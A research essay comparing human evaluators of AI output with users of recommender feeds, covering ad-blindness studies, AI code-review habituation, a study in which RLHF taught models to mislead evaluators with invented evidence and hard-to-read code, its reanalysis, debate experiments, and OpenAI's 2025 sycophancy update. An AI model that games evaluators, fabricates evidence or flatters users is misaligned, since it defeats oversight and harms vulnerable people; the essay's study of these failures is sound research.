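| Ignoring | Stops noticing adverts | Stops being impressed by a confident tone |
| Steering | Likes a song to get more of its kind | Marks down flattery she enjoyed, so that the AI will flatter less |
| Leaving | Uses the app less, or quits | Stops using the AI, or redoes its work by hand |
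| Growing more susceptible | Opens the app out of habit | Approves without reading |

Users limit exploitation when they ignore a recommender's tricks or stop using it, because the tricks become less rewarding for the system. They can also limit it less directly by steering the recommender. If people use the like button to ask for what they want on reflection, a system that learns from likes has less to exploit. Users who grow more susceptible make exploitation easier, because the same trick works better each time. The history of recommenders would lead us to underestimate how much AI can exploit evaluators if users mostly adapted in ways that limit exploitation and evaluators mostly don't.

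### How Google measured ad blindness

Ad blindness, a learned tendency to ignore adverts, is hard to measure because other things change while people are learning. If Google shows some users more adverts for three months and they click less by the end, the cause may be the season or another update to the search page. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that the effects of such changes can be larger than the effect of learning, and that they found it basically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

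One solution was to change the experiment so that both groups saw identical adverts as soon as the test ended. Any remaining difference in clicks then had to come from what people had learned in the earlier months. But nobody saw a result until the treatment was over.

Google ran a second experiment alongside the first to track users' learning as it happened. In the first, the same browsers received the new version every day. In the second, Google picked a fresh random set of browsers each day from a large pool that normally saw the old version, and gave them the new one for that day only. On any given day, both groups saw the same version and differed only in what they had seen before, so a gap in clicks between them measured learning.

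Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve of roughly the form

L(t) = L∞ · (1 − e^(−kt)),

where L(t) is the learned change after t days, L∞ is the level at which it settles, and k is the speed of learning, which was about the same for all ten. If half the change took 30 days, a two-week test would show 28% of it and a three-month test 88%. (The 30 days are invented.)

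*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that seeing or clicking on poor adverts made people less willing to click on later ones, while good adverts made them more willing, which the paper calls "sightedness". The quality of an advert included the quality of the page it led to. Google changed its advert auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and reported that both users and the business gained.

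This is the best evidence that users' resistance can restrain a company. The measurements are averages over large groups, so they don't show whether everyone learned or only some people did. They do show that people learned mostly from what happened after the click. People can see within seconds that a page is useless, and after landing on enough useless pages they can tell without an expert that the adverts are bad. The same process made people trust good adverts more, so ordinary learning about quality can lead people either to ignore adverts or to become more susceptible to them.

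### Users who steer their recommendations

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people act on their beliefs about how a recommender learns. They built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people over two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random, so nothing people did affected what they heard next, and only the instructions differed. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to listening time. Those told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those told about listening time rated 6.4.

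In a separate comparison, people who expected personal recommendations at the end rated 3.6 more songs than people who thought the study was about the public's taste. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds, apparently to give the algorithm more to learn from. They may have been trying to please the researchers, but they also used controls such as pause and rewind more, which the instructions never mentioned.

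Afterwards, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they "talk" to the algorithms on the platforms they use or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so. One had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear more punk, and others opened private browser windows or kept several accounts. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT sorted the free-text answers in ten sessions, and the share varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The participants were also not a representative sample of the public.

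Many of these people were helping the recommender learn their tastes, so steering isn't always resistance. The experiment did not test whether steering got anyone better recommendations. Steering does make the platform's data harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm could get more likes because people dislike its suggestions and are trying to correct them.

An evaluator can steer an AI only if her verdict affects what it does later and she knows that. A paid annotator may know that her ratings will train a model, and could mark down an answer to discourage a habit. A programmer who approves a code change is usually deciding about that change alone.

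### Users who put up with adverts

Facebook users barely reduce their use when the feed carries more adverts, which suggests that they don't resist strongly. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,810 US users who installed a desktop browser extension. After six weeks of normal use, the extension hid most adverts for some of them, cutting the share of adverts in what they saw by 82%. Their time on Facebook rose by only 6%, or about 40 seconds a day, and the planned analysis could not distinguish this from no change. The response was still small after 19 weeks.

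Nineteen weeks might be too short, but a much longer experiment found something similar. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no adverts to a random 0.5% of its users, assigned when they open their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people inside and outside this group in 2022. Those who saw adverts had spent 9.4% less time on Facebook in the previous week. The researchers also offered people money to give up Facebook for a month, actually paying a random few. The median amount people wanted was $31.04 among those who saw adverts and $31.95 among those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

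Several of these researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. The survey also covered only active users, so it would have missed anyone the adverts had driven away. Leaving can matter more on other services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, where more audio adverts reduced listening and led people to switch to paid subscriptions. The effect was three times as large as a one-month test would have suggested.

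The small response on Facebook may mean that users don't mind adverts much, or that they have learned to skip them so well that the adverts hardly bother them. A second treatment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggests that people still notice adverts. The extension replaced some users' adverts with ones that Facebook had chosen for other people. Time on Facebook did not clearly change in the first six weeks, but over 19 weeks it was 13% lower than in the comparison group. Like Google's users, these people seem to have learned slowly from the quality of what they were shown.

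Facebook also seems to show fewer adverts to users who tolerate them less. Users whom the researchers predicted to be more sensitive to adverts saw a share of adverts almost two percentage points lower than other users did, against an average of about 13%. If the platform does this deliberately, users who resist protect only themselves. An AI that remembered which reviewers complained could similarly take more care with them.

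Users' resistance to adverts therefore seems real but mild. Google's experiments measured clicks and Facebook's mainly measured time, so people could ignore bad adverts on both sites and still keep coming back. An evaluator who lacked this resistance would be only somewhat more vulnerable than a user. It would be worse if experience made her easier to win over.

### Reviewers who approve more

The longest record of people repeatedly judging AI output comes from code review. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, AI agents propose changes to programs, and a person decides whether to accept them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such changes between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52%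 became more approving and 28% became less so. They left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The AI's changes had not become noticeably smaller either. When Yu and colleagues compared the effects of reviewer experience and calendar date, experience mattered and the date added little.

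They think the most likely explanation is that reviewers had stopped looking as hard. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The companies behind the main agents updated those agents during 2025, which could have improved the code. The weak effect of the date counts against that explanation, but experienced reviewers may still have learned to give the agents tasks that the agents could do well.

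*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), by a team that included two of the same researchers, re-examined the same reviews, and its results make the idea of declining care look weaker. It confirmed the rise in approvals and found that it was gradual. But the comments reviewers still wrote did not get worse on any of four measures: variety of vocabulary, amount of information, how often they referred to specific code, and whether they asked for a concrete change. The average comment stayed at about 17 or 18 words. Reviewers' comments did change over time, but in a different way for each person. A manager who read the comments to check whether reviewers were still paying attention would probably have noticed no decline.

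Both papers cover only people who kept reviewing. The full dataset has 2,494 reviewers, but the 400 exclude anyone who gave up on AI-written code after two or three bad experiences. Some evaluators may have adapted by leaving, so the rise in approvals was measured only among those who stayed.

People who use coding agents also review requests to take individual actions, such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Anthropic was explaining why it had switched the default to a mode that relies less on such requests, so it had a reason to stress the number.

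Careful and careless users can have the same high approval rate. Suppose 1% of requests would do harm. One user refuses all of these and some merely inconvenient ones, 3% of requests in total. A second user refuses 3% at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the first stops every harmful one and the second lets 97% of them through. Someone could tell the two apart only by knowing which requests were harmful, for instance by planting some.

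Other figures from Anthropic suggest that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. New users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A second-hand summary, jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, puts the share above 40% after about 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something looks unusual. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for problems, which could catch more problems or fewer, but would work badly against an AI whose flawed steps look normal.

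The evidence leans towards evaluators becoming more lenient with experience, but it is limited. It consists mainly of two papers that share authors and study the same 400 reviewers, and a company's figures about its own product. None of it measures how many bad outputs passed review.

### Reasonable trust that goes wrong

A reviewer could become more lenient for good reasons and still end up vulnerable to flawed work. Suppose 10% of an AI's code changes contain a flaw. A careful check takes ten minutes and finds any flaw, while a quick read finds one flaw in ten. Each flaw that gets through takes 200 minutes to repair. The careful check is worth doing because it saves about 18 minutes of repair per change compared with the quick read.

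But if the reviewer starts with quick reads and never hears about the flaws she missed, she sees a flaw in only 1% of changes. If she takes that as the true rate, a careful check seems to save at most two minutes, so she sticks to quick reads and the AI keeps looking reliable. An AI trained on her approvals could make this worse, because training removes the flaws she notices.

People who clicked on bad adverts avoided this problem because they saw their mistake on the landing page. Evaluators can learn in the same way when someone tells them whether they were right. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) tested 254 Czech speakers, who read pairs of texts and guessed which one an AI had written. Some learned the answer after every pair, and the rest only at the end. Those who got immediate feedback became more accurate and better at judging how accurate they were. Many had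 started with wrong ideas about AI prose, for example about how stiff it would be.

This is encouraging, but recognizing an AI's style is easier to teach than finding its errors. The researchers knew who had written each text, so they could give the correct answer immediately, whereas evaluators never get reliable correction on many of their judgments of an AI's work.

### A chess engine that adapts back

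Chess gives quick and reliable feedback, so it shows what practice can do against a system built to beat people. LeelaQueenOdds is a chess engine that starts each game without its queen, normally a hopeless handicap. An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will answer perfectly, so it passes up attacks that a perfect player would refute. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the project's odds-playing bots became much stronger after their networks were trained further on games against an engine that imitates strong human play.

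Järviniemi, a good amateur rated about 2100 on the chess site Lichess, described playing the engine LeelaQueenOdds in a comment that Gwern's *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory* lists with research on fooling people. With one minute per player and one second added per move, Järviniemi needed more than 50 games to win one. With three minutes and two seconds, Järviniemi could compete by playing seriously. The engine seemed to attack weak spots that Järviniemi could feel but do little about. It was also hard to stop playing, because each loss felt like a near win, as in a casino. This is one person's impression, but extra time seems to have helped more than practice did, and Järviniemi kept coming back even though nobody had trained the engine to have that effect.

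Other players have found ways to win. The Lichess player ArnieChipmunk failed several times against a bot that starts without a knight, then beat it with an outdated opening with a terrible reputation, because the engine went for the wild complications. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a tournament where five people beat a bot that starts without a rook by steering the game into simpler positions.

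The people who run the bots also respond. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) explains that the operator updates the openings, chooses the network for each bot and tunes its settings. One bot, which starts without two knights, lost convincingly to a master in test games played with three minutes and an extra second per move, so the organizers removed the extra second for the coming challenge. A player's discovery may work only until the next update, and the operators can change the rules of the contest as well as the engine.

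These players have an advantage over a reviewer of AI work because they know within minutes whether they have won. The reviewer has more control over her time, since she or her employer usually decides how long she can take. In many experiments on training with human judgments, however, the researchers set the time limit.

### What a new model resets

Organizations can adapt even when individual evaluators don't. A developer who finds that annotators were misled by a certain style can rewrite the instructions, collect new judgments and retrain the reward model. Google did something similar when it changed its ad auction, although it had measured what users had learned. New judgments help only if the people giving them are no longer misled by that style.

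Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an AI's changes, taking a second look at long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers their own approval rates next to the defects that surfaced later. They did not test any of these measures. Rotation replaces reviewers who have become careless, but also those who have learned where an AI tends to go wrong. If most reviewers are becoming more lenient, rotation is probably still worth doing. Showing reviewers the later defects seems more promising, because it would let them learn from their mistakes and give them a reason to stay careful.

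A new model can make much of what evaluators have learned obsolete. Someone who knows that an AI invents references will check that they exist, and she may keep doing so after its successor has stopped inventing them and started to misreport what real ones contain. Feeds also change constantly, but they still contain adverts after an update, so users' habit of skipping them remains useful.

Trust may carry over better than this kind of knowledge, though the samples are too small to settle whether it does. Among GitHub reviewers who dealt with more than one AI agent, approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 percentage points for three of the agents. For a fourth, Cursor, approval fell by about ten points, but only ten reviewers had judged enough of its changes to be counted. If the pattern holds, evaluators will bring the trust they built up with earlier models to each new one, before they have had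 a chance to learn how it fails.

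## Is a person judging an answer harder to exploit than a person scrolling a feed?

Even the reviewers who approved more and more AI-written code had the job of looking for mistakes, which people scrolling a feed don't have. An evaluator can misjudge whether an answer is right, but someone who enjoys a short video isn't wrong about enjoying it, although she may later wish she had spent the evening differently.

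A person judging an answer could be harder to exploit than a person scrolling a feed. A misleading headline only has to look interesting for a second, while a wrong answer has to get past someone who expects some answers to be wrong. Her employer can also give her instructions, pay her more for correct verdicts, let her run any code in the answer, and test her on questions with known answers, whereas people scrolling a feed get no training.

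Judging an answer could also make a person easier to exploit. A user scrolling a feed knows better than anyone else whether a video bores her, but an evaluator may know much less than the AI about the subject of an answer, and she gets no signal when she misses a subtle bug. The AI can gain from the gap between what is right and what looks right to her, and that gap tends to grow as the questions get harder.

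### How often she can check

Which effect is larger depends mostly on how often the evaluator can check an answer for herself. Let c be the share of answers she can check, k the share that are correct, and v the chance that she approves an answer she can't check. If her checks always give the right verdict, the share she approves is

A = c·k + (1 − c)·v.

Suppose a round of training could raise the share of correct answers, k, by 5 percentage points or the share of convincing ones, v, by 20, because it is easier to make answers convincing than correct. The first change would add 5c points to the evaluator's approval rate, where c is the share of answers she can check, and the second would add 20(1 − c). Training would then favour correctness only if she could check more than 80% of the answers. The numbers are invented, and real training changes both quantities at once. But however hard she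 tries, an evaluator who can check few answers ends up rewarding how they look, much as a user scrolling a feed does.

### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

The most detailed test with real people is the experiment by Wen and colleagues. It included a programming run that rewarded passing the two simplest tests, and two reading runs in which each question had two possible answers. One reading run used the Chatbot Arena reward model, and the other used a reward model trained on people's earlier judgments of arguments about similar questions.

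Evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and 10 computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program. Approval rose in all three runs, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
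|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second reading run, the evaluators did worse than chance.

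These people had much of what should make an evaluator hard to exploit. The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, then dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who simply agreed with the model. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, the payment ranged from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident correct one. The readers could consult the story, and the programmers could write and run their own tests.

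The people judging the stories didn't have enough time to read them, because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people well over ten minutes. The programmers did have time to run tests. They spent slightly longer on each of the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540 before training, but still made more mistakes.

On the reading questions, the trained model invented evidence, including statistics, that evaluators found more believable than the original model's inventions. It also no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. Its wrong programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In the cases the researchers examined, these programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

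Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. These models became correct more often and misled evaluators much less than models given the other training. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Stories that were cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. They describe these problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Carroll had also worked on the simulated-user experiments by Williams and colleagues.

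The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered with certainty. When they repeated the training, the model learned to choose answer A almost every time in some runs and answer B in others. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story.

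In the formula above, c was therefore zero for the reward model, and the language model had little chance of raising k, so training could improve almost nothing except how convincing the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the version of the experiment that used Chatbot Arena preferences. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the whole story to both the language model and the reward model, and had the language model reason before answering. They also showed the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy and reward now rose together during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

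The shortened stories can't be the whole explanation, however. When the researchers restored them and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but reward hacking, which they defined as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. Either the newer model or the reasoning step must have made some difference, but the researchers lacked the computing budget to test these separately. Their definition is also narrow. A model that wins more approval while its accuracy stays flat is still misleading people, and Wen and colleagues had reported roughly that.

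Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the programming task or the other reading version, although that version's reward model hadn't seen the story either. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

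Wen's team replied that common training tools cut long inputs short, and that many companies, unlike the largest AI developers, may not be able to afford anything else. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real supervision, because people with little time can't check a long text. They still regard the result as unintended deception, but accept that others may draw the line elsewhere.

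The point about time is fair, since reviewers often judge work they can't check. But the language model didn't have access to most of the story either, so it usually had no honest way to earn approval. Developers would normally try to avoid that, and according to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper mentioned neither choice.

The human results still show that training can produce wrong answers that most evaluators will approve after three minutes, even when they have instructions, a bonus for being right and the source text. But the results are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

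### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users (the best-known case is a GPT-4o update that flattered people). But they are sceptical that Wen and colleagues' experiment reveals much about standard training, which relies on annotators, and they say feedback from annotators differs in important ways from feedback from users.

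A user who presses thumbs-up is saying that she liked the reply. Nobody has told her what counts as good, a developer can't drop her for poor judgment, and the model can get clues from her messages about what might please her. An annotator, by contrast, applies someone else's standard, usually to a stranger's question. The developer can compare her verdicts with other people's or with known answers, and can retrain or replace her.

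| | User of a feed or chatbot | Paid annotator | Reviewer at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants | Enjoyment or help | A verdict that fits the instructions | Work she can rely on |
| Who might notice a bad verdict | Often nobody, and there may be no right answer | The developer, where it knows the answer | Colleagues or customers, if the fault surfaces |
| What the system can learn about her | Her history or her messages | Usually very little | Her requests and past approvals |

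Chatbot users resemble people scrolling a feed, since both reward whatever pleased them and the system can adjust to them. Evidence from feeds is therefore most relevant to models trained on chatbot users' feedback. It probably overstates the danger when the feedback comes from annotators who have time, training and a way to check answers, because they are much less like feed users. Chatbot users do have one advantage over annotators, because they may eventually find out that an answer was bad.

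Real feedback often falls between these two positions. Chatbot Arena visitors compare answers as annotators do, but they choose their own questions, and nobody gives them a standard to apply. A programmer who approves an AI's code wants it to work, yet she may have no more time to check it than someone scrolling a feed. If an annotator has three minutes for a story that takes fifteen to read, her instructions don't help much, because she has to go by her impression of the argument.

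The reanalysis suggests that the reward model's access to the facts can matter as much as the source of the feedback. The repaired experiment still based its reward on ordinary users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, but training on those preferences made the answers more accurate once the reward model was given the story.

### Help with checking

An AI's help might let an evaluator check an answer they couldn't check alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court cases in which one side had failed to respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers decided whether the documents met the requirements for a ruling. With an AI assistant that pointed them to the relevant passages, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24–34% faster.

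The kind of help people get seems to matter. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of AI help. Search results and selected evidence significantly raised their accuracy, to 73.3%. When the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were added, people did not do significantly better than with no help, and those who read a debate did significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. One possible reason is that an AI's opinion helps people when it is right and harms them when it is wrong. Evidence lets people check a claim for themselves, while an argument can also persuade them.

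In AI debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this idea with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments unfamiliar to most people, such as nuclear fusion and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and the other defended a plausible false one.

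People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Others questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which could be true or false. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their confidence rose. The second setup is closer to ordinary RLHF, where one model presents its answer and nobody argues against it.

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but it somewhat overstates the benefit. The debate group began below 50%, so guessing again at random would have improved its score. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would score 57.6% or better about one time in eleven. The voting results are stronger evidence. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave confident judges more weight, the groups' scores rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added no further gain.

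AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who replace human judges with cheap models therefore can't assume that debate will help those models as it seems to help people.

Debaters in these experiments had no training in winning over a judge. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested AI assistance on subtle, misleading errors, the kind evaluators most need help with. Carro and colleagues cite two newer attempts to train with debate. In one, training against a weaker AI judge improved answers to math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. We can't tell from either result how human judges would fare against debaters trained to beat them.

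### Errors that evaluators share

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. If all five miss the same kind of flaw, the majority misses it too. *Cognitive Science*, by the Alignment Project, a fund for AI alignment research, lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the sources of such systematic error. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, voting didn't significantly help when the AI judges were all copies of one model.

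In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, written for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025, Geoffrey Irving assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Irving, who helped propose AI debate in 2018, changes its rules to allow for these errors. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, may replace the human answers to a fraction ε of the questions with any answers he chooses. With ideal debaters, Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of human errors that small.

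The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose what to ask. They could steer the argument towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%.

If people are wrong on a fraction ε of questions as they normally come up, and the debaters raise no question more than m times as often as normal, then people are wrong on at most m·ε of the debaters' questions. When ε is 1%, steering that makes some questions up to five times as common could raise the error rate to as much as 5%. At a hundred times, the bound reaches 100% and gives no protection.

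*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that do research. Optimization leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and these may not resemble the mistakes people make. If they don't, a reviewer's experience of checking colleagues' work is a poor guide to where to look.

Reviewers can miss a larger share of flaws even while an AI is improving. Suppose that 1,000 outputs contain 90 obvious flaws, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They miss 12.5 flaws on average, or one in eight. If training then removes every obvious flaw, they miss 8 of the remaining 10. Fewer flaws get through, but the reviewers look far worse because the share they miss has risen from 12.5% to 80%. Such a rise is therefore not always bad news, but it was in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the number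 of wrong answers had barely fallen.

UK AISI points out that developers can at least learn which questions an AI tends to raise by observing how trained debaters behave, so they could test human judges on those questions instead of ordinary ones. In the discussion of the post, a reader objected that for many such questions nobody has the true answers to compare with. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers, which would give a rough estimate of ε. That works only for questions that extra time and expertise can settle.

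## What do chatbots trained on user reactions show?

ChatGPT resembles an AI under review because it composes every answer, and it resembles a recommendation feed because OpenAI learns from the reactions of hundreds of millions of users. The difference between the two cases is therefore already partly one of degree. In April 2025 this combination went wrong. OpenAI explained how in two public posts, and journalists have since added details from people inside the company.

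### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the model behind ChatGPT. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Engineers decide how much weight each signal gets, much as a platform's staff weight the predictions that rank a feed.

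The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and the chatbot's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer's score. The frank answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training keeps pushing the model towards it. Engineers who tested each change alone would not see the problem.

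Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, tried the new version on a small group of users in an A/B test, and asked experienced staff to chat with it in "vibe checks". The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some staff said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

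*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In an A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged it. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

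On either account, people paid to judge the model noticed something wrong with a version that ordinary users preferred. That supports the idea that evaluators are harder to win over than users. They had a written standard to apply, OpenAI's Model Spec, and long experience of how the model usually behaved. But they were judging tone, which is visible in almost every reply, and they might not have caught a well-argued falsehood.

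OpenAI began releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By the weekend people were complaining about the chatbot's excessive and inappropriate praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an older version on Monday, which took about a day.

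### What took longer to notice

Users rejected HH within days, but many of them had already been using a version with a milder form of the same behaviour. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. After the HH launch, he said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. That version may have seemed restrained after HH. OpenAI didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding, so it remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

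Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have fallen ill anyway, but they suggest the kind of harm that an average over users would hide. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that share from 0.05% to 0.07%, an A/B test would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI would also have to search conversations for such signs, which it wasn't yet doing in spring 2025.

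The quick reaction to HH is therefore reassuring mainly about crude exploits. Flattery that everyone gets in nearly every reply is easy to spot and screenshot. A habit that appears only with certain people, or that can't be detected from any single reply, could last much longer. If nobody has noticed such a habit, it won't appear in any account of what went wrong.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI toned down teaser-style phrases, such as "You'll never believe…", in the answers of GPT-5.3 Instant. These phrases are less blatant than HH's flattery and invite another message without making a false claim. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how the model picked them up, so outsiders can't tell whether training rewarded longer conversations.

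OpenAI has reduced the flattery since it began testing for it. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports the company's claim that GPT-5 was over two thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor. It also describes research by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Developers can apparently reduce an exploit once they have a test for it, but that does little about exploits nobody has thought to test for.

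### Return visits as a yardstick

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that some colleagues didn't see why this tracking mattered. By April 2025, the rate of daily or weekly returns had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful enough to come back. That October, Turley told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

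According to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers to the same question millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. One person who worked on the model called the resulting rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training to limit their influence.

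In these accounts, preferences trained the model, while return visits helped OpenAI choose which version to release. Choosing among a few versions is a weak form of search. Picking the best of five provides about 2.3 bits of information. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025, so a choice of that size each time would total about 12 bits. A user's choice between two answers provides up to one bit, so training could collect more than 12 bits within seconds. But the launch test determined which trained version everyone received, and in HH's case it favoured the more flattering one.

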